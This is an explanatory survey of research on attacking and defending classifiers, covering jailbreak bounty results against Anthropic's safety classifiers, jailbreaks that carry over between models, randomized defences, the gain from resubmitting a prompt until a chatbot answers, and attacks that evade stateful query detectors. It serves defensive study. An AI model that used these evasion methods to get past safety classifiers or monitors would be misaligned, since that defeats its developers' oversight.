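A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, which makes it less useful to attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions with and without two jailbreaks. The model scored 74.2% without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Because the two drops differed so much, they expect attackers to find techniques that lower the score less.

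Developers have begun to consider reuse when rating a jailbreak's severity. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework earlier that year, when it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5.

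### The price of the first discovery

Since a universal jailbreak can be shared, a defender needs to know how much work it takes to find the first one. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured this for four versions of their classifiers. The oldest classified questions and answers separately. Its replacement, an "exchange classifier", classified each answer together with its question, because some answers look harmless on their own. The next version screened exchanges with a classifier that needed little compute and sent only the ones it flagged to a better classifier. In the final version, the first check was a probe, a very small classifier applied to the language model's internal activity while the model writes.

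Paid testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A weakness counted as high-risk if one attack got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Dividing the testers' total queries by the number of high-risk weaknesses gives the average number of queries needed to find one.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk weaknesses | Queries per discovery | 95% range |
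|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 31,000 to 100,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 31,000 to 930,000 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 49,000 to 350,000 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 36,000 to 7.8 million |

The last column shows how uncertain these estimates are, assuming discoveries came at random and independently. The ranges overlap a great deal. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain the final system's result. Improvement is the more likely explanation, partly because the developers made the testers' task easier for the two latest systems by raising the top prize to $35,000 and providing sample questions with the marking schemes. The final system also refused only 0.05% of ordinary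 traffic, so its robustness did not come from blocking many harmless requests.

If 10,000 people each sent 20 queries and searched as well as the paid testers did, the group would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one high-risk weakness in the oldest system and a 64% chance in the final one. Only one person can use the weakness if the finder keeps it private, but posting it online lets all 10,000 use it without repeating the search. The average success rate during the search is almost no help in predicting whether the finder will share it, but the defender can use the number of queries per discovery to estimate how long it will take for someone to find the first weakness.

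Attacks that got all eight questions answered were rarer. Testers found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in about 1,736 hours. Its only high-risk weakness took 30 hours to discover.

The bounty testers had not found a fully universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either. But according to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore shows what paid volunteers could do in 1,736 hours, and a better-equipped attacker may well do more.

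Other testers have found that some models are taking longer to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find them for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, and reports that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. He attributes the improved resistance to developers' investment in safeguards.

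*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key" and requires it to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI built tools that combine known techniques automatically, and calculated what an attacker using them would have to spend to find such a jailbreak. In July 2026 the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Even $14,000 is a small sum if thousands of people can use the same jailbreak.

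### Other classifiers and other copies

An attacker may be able to defeat one classifier with a weakness he found by searching another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six networks and tested each pattern on the other five.

| Pattern computed for | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
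| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

An attacker who had computed a pattern on his own VGG-19 could change another network's answer on more than half of all pictures without first querying it. Goodfellow applies this to the guarded entrance. If failures transfer easily, intruders who cannot buy the face recognition system can build one or more similar systems and search those for failures.

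The networks were all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which may have led them to rely on the same unreliable cues. Similar design also matters, since the pattern from VGG-16 transferred best to the closely related VGG-19, and vice versa. The experiment cannot separate the effects of training data and design because it included no network trained on different data.

Jailbreaks also carry over between language models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, worked unchanged on V4-Pro. An interview in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small models with downloadable parameters and then used directly on leading commercial systems.

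An input that fools one copy of a deterministic classifier will fool every identical copy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, consider a company that sells one model to many customers, for example for use in self-driving cars. An attacker might need 10,000 tries to find a way to alter a road sign so that the model misreads it. He cannot make those tries on a stranger's car, but he can make them on his own and then leave the altered sign by the road where other cars will pass it.

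One proposal is to give every buyer a different copy. On a set of traffic sign pictures, with one standard per-input attack, only 6.5% of the alterations found on one copy worked on another when the seller had trained each copy separately. This is far below the rates in the table above, even though the copies were trained on the same data. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. Attacks of this sort look for the smallest change that fools one copy, so the altered picture ends up only just across that copy's boundary, and another copy's boundary may lie slightly further away.

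Training a separate model for each buyer takes a lot of computation, so the group also modified copies of a single trained model. They added decoys, small areas where the model's scores change steeply, in different places in each copy. An attacker's search tends to stop at the nearest decoy, where it finds an error that other copies do not share. With the decoys, the share of alterations that carried over to other copies fell to 0.5%.

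Attackers can respond by pooling their copies and looking for an alteration that works on all of them. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, found that the attackers' success rate against another buyer rose in proportion to the number of copies they had. An alteration that defeats many copies is more likely to exploit a weakness of the original model, which every buyer's copy shares. The researchers improved the defence by making the strength of the decoys depend on how close an input is to the decision boundary, and the success rate levelled off at about 15%.

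Both papers measure attacks that alter an input and search step by step for an error. The decoys are meant to mislead that search, so they do little against the test set attack, which doesn't use one. The seller makes every copy from the same original and tries to keep the classifications of ordinary pictures unchanged, so most of the original's mistakes on such pictures probably remain in every copy.

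## Why randomness inside a fixed classifier does not solve the problem

The test set attack works because the classifier gives the same wrong answer every time it receives the same input. Selling each buyer a different copy doesn't change this, since each copy still answers consistently. A defender might therefore randomize the answers, so that an input that fooled the classifier once may not fool it again. This lowers the success rate of some attackers but does not remove the weakness, and it makes the attack easier for anyone who needs to succeed only once.

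### Answers with fixed odds

Each time someone submits an input $x$, a stochastic classifier randomly draws an answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$. The classifier is static as long as these probabilities stay the same.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, describe three common designs. The classifier can add random noise to the input, add noise to its own parameters, or pick one model at random from a fixed set for each query. (Some operators also replace the models in the set over time, which makes the classifier dynamic.)

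Let $y^*$ be the correct answer for $x$. The error rate at that one input is

$$r_x = 1 - p(y^* \mid x).$$

For a deterministic classifier, $r_x$ is always 0 or 1. The ordinary error rate $r$ is the average of $r_x$ over ordinary inputs, so a classifier that is always wrong on 2% of inputs has the same $r$ as one that is wrong 2% of the time on every input. An attacker who repeats his best input will get nearly 100% errors from the first classifier but only 2% from the second.

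### The attacker who wants a high success rate

Goodfellow argues that a classifier with fixed odds remains "quite vulnerable" to repetition. Suppose that at some input $x$ the correct answer is not the most probable one. Some wrong answer $y'$ is then more probable, and since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1,

$$p(y^* \mid x) < p(y' \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y^* \mid x) + p(y' \mid x) \le 1 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r_x > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

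An attacker who finds an input that the classifier gets wrong more than half the time can submit it indefinitely. Goodfellow concludes that randomness can at best reduce the long-run error rate under attack to 50%, unless the ordinary error rate is zero.

That exception is a little too narrow. It should cover any classifier whose most probable answer is correct on every input, even if its error rate is above zero. For example, if a classifier errs 2% of the time on every input, no input gives the attacker more than a 2% chance of success per attempt. The defender could also run this classifier many times on each input and take the most common answer, which would almost always be correct. Real models tend to err consistently on particular inputs. The most common answer to those inputs is wrong, so voting would make the classifier get them wrong almost every time.

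For a more realistic example, suppose a stochastic classifier errs 2% of the time on 98 of every 100 ordinary inputs and 70% of the time on the other two. Its ordinary error rate is about 3.4%. If the defender took a vote over many draws, the classifier would become practically deterministic, with an error rate of 2%. Goodfellow's CIFAR-10 classifier has the same error rate, and an attacker with 10,000 queries made it err 99.5% of the time.

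The attacker has more work to do against the stochastic version, because the first error he sees may be a fluke. In this example, 58% of first errors come from inputs that the classifier usually gets right, so he has to resubmit each suspicious input and count the errors. Ten repeats are nearly always enough, since a weak input produces seven errors on average and any other input 0.2. He needs about 30 queries to find each suspicious input and 10 to check it. On average he has to check 2.4 of them to find a weak one, so the search takes about 95 queries instead of 50. He spends the rest of his 10,000 queries on the weak input, and about 69% of the total produce errors.

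Randomness cut the attacker's success rate from 99.5% to 69%, but the classifier now makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The attacker's search for a weakness takes only slightly more effort.

The attacker also has to decide when to stop searching, which Goodfellow describes as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Having found an input with a 70% error rate, he might look for one with 95%. If that takes another 1,500 queries, he gives up about 1,050 errors and then gains an average of 0.25 errors on each later query. The search is worthwhile only if more than 4,200 queries remain when it ends, so it makes sense for an attacker with 10,000 queries but not for one with 3,000. A white-box attacker can avoid the problem by measuring $r_x$ for many inputs on his own copy of the classifier and starting the live attack with the best one.

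Randomness offers more protection when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With $k$ classes, the most probable answer can have a probability barely above $1/k$, so Goodfellow puts the guaranteed success rate of a targeted attack at $1/k$ rather than one half. This is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. A spam filter has only two classes, so the rate is still one half, and a spammer can make up for the lost messages by sending twice as many.

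### The attacker who needs one success

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can keep submitting the same input. They call his advantage the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who ask their parents for something until they get it. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's answers.

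Let $p = 1 - r_x$ be the chance that the classifier answers correctly on one try. If it makes its random choices afresh each time, the chance that it answers correctly on all $N$ tries is $p^N$, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is

$$1 - p^N = 1 - (1 - r_x)^N .$$

| Error rate at the input ($r_x$) | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
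|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | about 300 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% | about 150 |
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 30 |

A test set attacker has to find an input that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who nags a randomized classifier can keep resubmitting an input that it gets right 98% of the time. Randomness therefore exposes the defender to people who must get one specific file or picture through and would otherwise have to alter it. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) mentions a proposal to confuse attackers with a filter that gives the correct answer only 80% of the time. An attacker would have an 89% chance of getting past such a filter at least once in ten tries.

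An attacker often needs only one success. Malware may need to enter a company's network only once, and a person who gets a dangerous recipe from a chatbot can save it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may refuse a prompt and later answer the same one.

Published success rates for jailbreaks do not directly show how much an attacker gains by resubmitting the same prompt. If Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra were every prompt's chance of success on each submission, an attacker who submitted one prompt 100 times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. If a few prompts always worked and the rest never did, resubmitting a failed prompt would achieve nothing. A defender can find out which is closer to the truth only by submitting the same prompts repeatedly and recording how often each one works.

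### Comparing fresh randomness with frozen randomness

Lucas and colleagues compare a stochastic classifier with a deterministic version of itself. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the defender resets the seed before every query, the classifier uses the same noise, so it gives the same answer to the same input.

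On average over inputs and seeds, a stochastic classifier is more vulnerable than its deterministic version to an attacker who keeps trying, but this is not true for every input. If 100 inputs each have a 2% error rate, freezing the randomness makes about two of them permanent mistakes and the other 98 permanently safe. With fresh randomness on each try, an attacker who tries each input 100 times will get about 87 of them through at least once. For the two inputs that the frozen classifier gets wrong every time, however, fresh randomness is better for the defender. A test set attacker looks for these inputs.

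Whether randomness helps the defender therefore depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | Frozen randomness | Fresh randomness on every query | Effect of fresh randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success with a given input ($r_x$ = 2%) | 2% chance, however often he tries | 87% chance within 100 tries | Helps the attacker |
| A high long-run success rate with any input | Nearly 100% once he finds a mistake | $r_x$ at the weakest input he finds, which is above 50% if the most probable answer there is wrong | Lowers the ceiling but leaves the attack possible |

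A defender could try to avoid this choice by calculating the random seed from the input. An exact repeat would then always get the same answer, while different inputs would get different noise. But an attacker could get new noise by changing one pixel, so he could still submit nearly identical pictures until one succeeded.

### Experiments on CIFAR-10

Lucas and colleagues first tested the Nag Factor on randomized smoothing. This defence adds different random noise to each of $n$ copies of an image, classifies the copies with an ordinary "base" classifier, and returns the most common answer. To calculate how often repeated predictions on the same image would be wrong, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and divided the results into groups of $n$, treating each group's vote as one prediction. They compared the results with a version that used the same noise for every prediction.

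The stochastic version was less robust at every value of $n$ tested, including 100, the value the defence's inventors used. Its accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the frozen version's accuracy stayed the same.

Larger votes reduce the Nag Factor more for some images than for others. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gets 70% of the noisy copies of an image right. A vote of 101 copies then goes wrong about once in 75,000 tries, so nagging will almost certainly fail. If the classifier gets only 55% right, the vote goes wrong about one time in six, and ten tries give the attacker about an 80% chance of success. The remaining risk comes from such borderline images, and an attacker who can alter an image can try to make it borderline.

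The researchers then checked whether these defences need randomness to resist per-input attacks. They froze the noise in three of them and attacked the frozen and random versions with PGD, which uses the model's internals. For randomized smoothing, the two were equally robust once the vote included about five copies, which suggests that the protection comes from voting rather than unpredictability. The second defence adds noise and then adjusts the image to make it more like the training data, as judged by the model. Its frozen and random versions performed almost identically.

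The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise). With one fixed noise pattern, it classified 67% of attacked images correctly. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and full randomness to 88%.

Lucas and colleagues stress that the version with frozen noise kept about three quarters of the robustness, but freezing the noise raised the share of images misclassified under attack from 12% to 33%, a large loss for the defender. However, a defence that cycled through three fixed patterns did as well as the fully random one. Three patterns are few enough for an attacker to study and target all at once, so the random version's 88% accuracy under attack may partly reflect an attack poorly suited to changing noise. The test also did not count successes from resubmitting a finished image,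 which would help the attacker only against the random version.

Randomness also makes testing harder. With a deterministic classifier, the tester can try a grid of points in a small slice of the space around an image and check whether the usual attacks find the errors that the grid reveals. The researchers did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that others had already broken. Of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, the grid search identified 95%, a single run of PGD 63%, and 20 runs 91%. The defence had made errors harder for PGD to find without removing them. If the classifier were random, its outputs at the grid points could change between runs, which would make the comparison much less clear.

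### Why random changes to the input looked effective

Many stochastic defences alter each input at random before classifying it, for example by rotating or resizing an image. Attackers usually search for a change that works under most of these alterations by averaging over many of them at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that this averaging was mostly unnecessary. They repeated published attacks on five stochastic defences without averaging at each step and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against one defence, the attack needed only 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the original test. An attack that takes many small steps meets a different random alteration at each one, so it averages over them anyway.

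Defenders can use stronger randomness, but the model then misclassifies many ordinary images. To restore its accuracy, they train it further on randomly altered images, which teaches it to give the same answer whatever the alteration. Gao and colleagues show that this training also removes the protection. One defence they tested applies several random transformations in a row. Before the extra training it stopped many attacks, but afterwards the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

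They explain the effect with a simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution centred on $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best undefended classifier checks the input's sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, and retraining moves the boundary to correct for the resulting shift in the inputs. The following figures come from their formulas, with noise of standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can move each input by 0.5.

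| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Still correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random noise, with retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Random noise lowers the total number of correct answers under attack. It scores slightly better in the last column, the measure that Gao and colleagues use, only because the classifier has fewer correct answers left to lose. This apparent benefit disappears as the defender restores accuracy through retraining and voting. Gao and colleagues conclude that the "robustness" of these defences comes from errors that the randomness introduces, and an attacker who keeps resubmitting the same input is waiting for errors of this kind.

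### Slowing down the search

Randomness does help against an attacker who has few queries and sees only the classifier's answers. He has to work out which changes to his input bring it closer to acceptance, and random answers make it hard to tell a useful change from luck. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders such black-box attacks, as do Gao and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues add that a patient attacker may still be able to work out which random alterations the defence uses, then use his own computer to calculate their average effect, unless the defender changes the alterations over time.

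Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, measured how much randomness protects a spam filter. The filter used decision trees, which classify a message through a series of tests on features such as the frequency of dollar signs. Yang and Chen trained a varied collection of trees and used a random selection of them for each message. The attacker changed one feature at a time until the filter accepted the message. When he could change up to four of the 57 features, he succeeded with 64% of messages against a standard collection of trees and 35% against the randomized one. On network intrusion data, where he could change three of 14 features, his success rate fell from 95% to 55%.

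With this protection, the filter still caught nearly as much spam as before. But some of the protection came from the training, which discouraged the trees from all relying on the same few features. The simulated attacker also never resubmitted a rejected message unchanged. Each resubmission would have faced a new selection of trees, so the 35% could have risen with every try.

### Proofs that rely on random noise

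The certificates of randomized smoothing also depend on randomness. Let $q$ be the share of all possible noisy copies of an image that the base classifier assigns to the winning class. *EvA* (2025) explains that this share changes slowly as the image changes, whatever the base classifier, so the vote cannot change as long as the share stays above one half. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share after the image has moved a distance $d$ is at least

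$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, for example, the certified distance is about 0.64.

No one can classify every possible noisy copy, so the defender estimates $q$ from a random sample. The estimate is sound only if the sample is independent of the image. If the noise is frozen, an attacker who knows it can design an image to exploit it, and Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate then no longer holds. In practice, their attacks did no better against frozen noise than against fresh noise, as long as the classifier used at least five copies. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) partly explains this by proving that a majority vote over enough random draws, all fixed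 in advance, will very probably perform about as well as the original stochastic classifier.

The certificate describes the ideal vote over all possible noise, and that vote is deterministic. The classifier's output is random only because the defender has to estimate the vote. Using more noisy copies reduces the Nag Factor, but it also makes the classifier's mistakes more consistent, and a test set attacker can repeat any mistake he finds.

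### What game theory says about mixed strategies

In many games, an opponent who knows that a player always makes the same move can beat that player, but choosing moves at random prevents this. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, apply this idea to a two-class classifier and an attacker who can slightly alter inputs. They assume the attacker is penalized for altering inputs, and so alters only those close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it.

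If neither side uses randomness, the game has no stable outcome. When the attacker moves inputs of one class across the boundary, he leaves an empty strip, and the defender does better by reassigning that strip to the other class. This changes which alterations are worth making, so the attacker changes his plan. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better against this attacker. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that if both sides may randomize, there is always at least an approximately stable outcome.

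Gnecco Heredia and colleagues identify where the advantage comes from. Suppose that an attacker can alter a picture to fool model A, or alter it differently to fool model B, but that no single alteration fools both. If the defender always uses A, the attacker always wins, but if the defender tosses a coin between A and B, the attacker wins only half the time. At each input, the benefit is the share of models that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that he can fool with one alteration. Averaged over inputs, this gives

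$$\text{error rate of the mixture} = \text{average error rate of the models} - \text{average benefit},$$

with all error rates measured under attack. In one of their examples, the best straight-line classifiers have an error rate of $1/3$. An equal mixture of two of them gains $1/12$ and so has an error rate of $1/4$.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any stochastic classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust, so the defender does not have to answer at random. Suppose that a stochastic filter blocks an input with probability $h(x)$. The defender can instead choose a threshold $\alpha$ and block every input for which $h(x) > \alpha$. The stochastic filter's error rate under attack is at least the average error rate of these threshold filters over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At least one threshold filter has an error rate no higher than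 that average, and therefore no higher than the stochastic filter's. The result does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker is penalized for altering inputs.

It covers spam filters, malware detectors and other filters that only block or allow. With more than two classes, a randomised classifier can outperform every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several examples in which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable error rate under attack. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) makes a related case for randomness when people change their own data to get a favourable decision, but offers no efficient way to train such a classifier.

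Choosing a model at random can also save computation, because the defender runs one model per query instead of all of them. But building a good mixture has been hard. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that later work found the existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than originally claimed.

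These game-theoretic results all concern the average error rate when the attacker gets one try at each input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say they study long-run average performance, whereas Lucas and colleagues study an attacker who needs only one success in $N$ tries. In the example with models A and B, the coin toss halves the attacker's success rate on a single try. But if he can resubmit the same altered picture ten times, his chance of at least one success is 99.9%.

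## Limiting queries and recognising repeats

A static classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. Goodfellow proposed a deliberately simple remedy, the memorization defence, in which the classifier stores every input it receives and abstains when it receives the same input again. This makes the classifier dynamic, because its answer to an input changes after the first query.

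### The memorization defence

Only new inputs get an answer, so only new inputs can produce errors. Suppose an attacker spends a share $u$ of his $m$ queries on new, ordinary inputs and the rest on repeats. The classifier gets a share $r$ of the new inputs wrong and abstains on the repeats, so its expected error rate under attack is

$$\tilde r = \frac{r \cdot um}{m} = ru \le r .$$

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate. If he finds a mistake and spends his remaining queries repeating it, he gets only one error in total, because the memory recognises the repeats. Without the memory, he would get about 9,951. If he never repeats a query, he gets about 200 errors, as many as ordinary users would get by accident.

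No static classifier can match this unless it errs equally often on every input. Since $r$ is an average error rate, some inputs must have an error rate of at least $r$, and an attacker who finds the worst one can submit it repeatedly without limit.

The attacker can still make the classifier abstain on almost all of his queries. A spam filter can tolerate this by treating every abstention as spam. For classifiers that cannot abstain, Goodfellow suggests assigning repeated queries a random class. With $k$ classes, an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer gets it only $1/k$ of the time. But with ten classes a random answer is wrong nine times in ten, so this doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any error.

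Goodfellow did not intend the defence for real use. Its main drawback is that honest people also send duplicates. If a newsletter goes to 10,000 subscribers, a spam filter using the defence classifies the first copy and abstains on the other 9,999. If the filter treats abstentions as spam, at most one subscriber receives the newsletter.

An attacker can also evade a check for exact repeats by adding a little noise to each copy. The defender could respond by rejecting approximate matches too. Goodfellow left the outcome for others to study.

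A white-box attacker doesn't need to repeat inputs. At an error rate of 2%, he can test about 500,000 ordinary inputs on his own copy of the classifier, collect 10,000 different mistakes, and submit each once, so that every live query causes an error. The limit of $r$ also holds only if the new inputs are ordinary. An attacker with a universal pattern can add it to a different photograph each time and cause far more errors than $r$ allows.

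### Recognising near-copies

Stateful detection looks for inputs similar to earlier ones, not just exact repeats. Researchers developed it against black-box per-input attacks, in which the attacker submits hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to learn which changes help fool the classifier. The detector reduces each query to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier queries. If too many are similar, the operator rejects the query or closes the account.

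Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built such a detector for CIFAR-10 in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and different numbers to unrelated pictures. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the ordinary training pictures if a user sent them in random order.

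Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but only after the detector had flagged them an average of 288 and 6,377 times. Each detection closes an account, so the attacker would need that many accounts to disguise one picture. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks to avoid their own detector, the best one succeeded in 76% of trials and still set off 97 detections.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses a different kind of fingerprint. The detector first rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window along the rounded values, 20 at a time for a small picture, and puts each window through a hash function, which turns it into a number that is hard to convert back. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows. The detector keeps the 50 highest hash values and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier query. A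 secret value mixed into the hashes keeps an attacker from calculating them.

| | Chen and colleagues' detector | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 256 numbers from a neural network | 50 hash values |
| Compared with | Earlier queries from the same account | Earlier queries from all accounts |
| Response | Close the account | Reject the query |
| False positives on ordinary test pictures | 0.1%, by choice of threshold | Below 0.1% |
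| Share of attack queries flagged (CIFAR-10) | 1.0% to 1.8% | 68.8% to 99.6% |
| Success of attackers who carry on after detection (CIFAR-10) | 78% to 100% | 0% within 100,000 queries |

The last two rows come from Li and colleagues' tests of five attacks on both detectors. The earlier detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, and it clears its store after each detection on the assumption that closing the account ends the attack. Blacklight usually detected an attack within seven queries, but needed up to 48 for one slower attack.

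These results concern per-input attacks. In the test set attack, a person looking for any mistake submits unrelated pictures, so his search looks like ordinary use to either detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so someone content with any misclassified picture would need about 13 tries, well below the 50 queries their detector needs.

Detection becomes possible when the attacker starts repeating the mistake. Chen and colleagues' detector would let through roughly 50 copies from each account, and he could continue from a new account without searching again. Blacklight, like the memorization defence, would reject the second copy, whoever sent it. Unlike that defence, it would also reject copies with slight noise. Neither detector stops an attacker who brings a large supply of different mistakes.

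Blacklight also has to clear its store periodically, and Li and colleagues suggest doing so daily. This hardly helps a per-input attacker, because the fastest attack they tested would take about three years if he stopped after every rejection and waited for the next reset. A test set attacker gains more, because the mistake he has found works again after every reset. He gets one use a day, which is useless for mass advertising but may be enough to get malware into a network.

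### What adaptive attackers achieved

Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested their detectors against attackers who knew about them and tried to avoid them, and both concluded that their detectors held up. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. They attacked these two detectors and two others, one of which protected a malware classifier. Against each detector, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more on at least one dataset. Earlier attempts to get past Blacklight had almost always failed.

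The attackers learned from the detectors' responses how far apart their queries had to be. A rejection meant that a query was too similar to an earlier one, and an answer meant that it was different enough. Feng and colleagues left the detectors running throughout, so the attackers had to learn this under live conditions.

Evasion took little extra effort. One attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed about 900 queries without a detector and about 1,500 with Blacklight in place. At image services' prices, the detector added from under $1 to about $18 to the attacker's bill. Chen and colleagues had estimated that avoiding their detector completely would cost an attacker about $1,500 per picture, compared with $20 without it. Their estimate was reasonable for the attacks they knew about, but they had assumed nobody would invent better ones.

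Simple repairs did not help much. One attack still succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight and another detector running together. Changing Blacklight's window size or how coarsely it rounds made little difference. Giving random answers to suspicious queries would hide some of the information that a rejection reveals, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might then get a wrong answer for an unaltered picture by submitting it twice.

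Blacklight has also been tested on text, against an attack that replaces words with synonyms to fool a classifier of film reviews. It reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on 100 reviews. A preliminary version of the attack, adapted to evade Blacklight, raised the rate to 78% but altered a fifth of the words on average. Such changes may be acceptable to a spammer if the message still carries the advertisement.

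### The similarity threshold

The defender can catch more attacks by counting less similar queries as matches, but he will then flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this formally. Let $H(x)$ be the fingerprint of a picture $x$, let $\delta$ be the attacker's alteration, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two unrelated ordinary pictures. If the detector flags any two fingerprints no further apart than $\tau$, then

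$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr\big[\lVert H(x)-H(x+\delta)\rVert \le \tau\big],$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \Pr\big[\lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert \le \tau\big].$$

Raising $\tau$ raises both rates. The attacker can reduce the detection rate by increasing $\delta$, but if $\delta$ is too large, he no longer learns anything useful about the original picture from his queries.

Hooda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on detection. Let $M$ be the average distance between ordinary pictures. Let $K_U$ be the largest factor by which fingerprinting can stretch the distance between two pictures, and let $K_L$ be the smallest. If the false-positive rate is $\alpha$, then

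$$\text{detection rate} \le \Pr\!\left[\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

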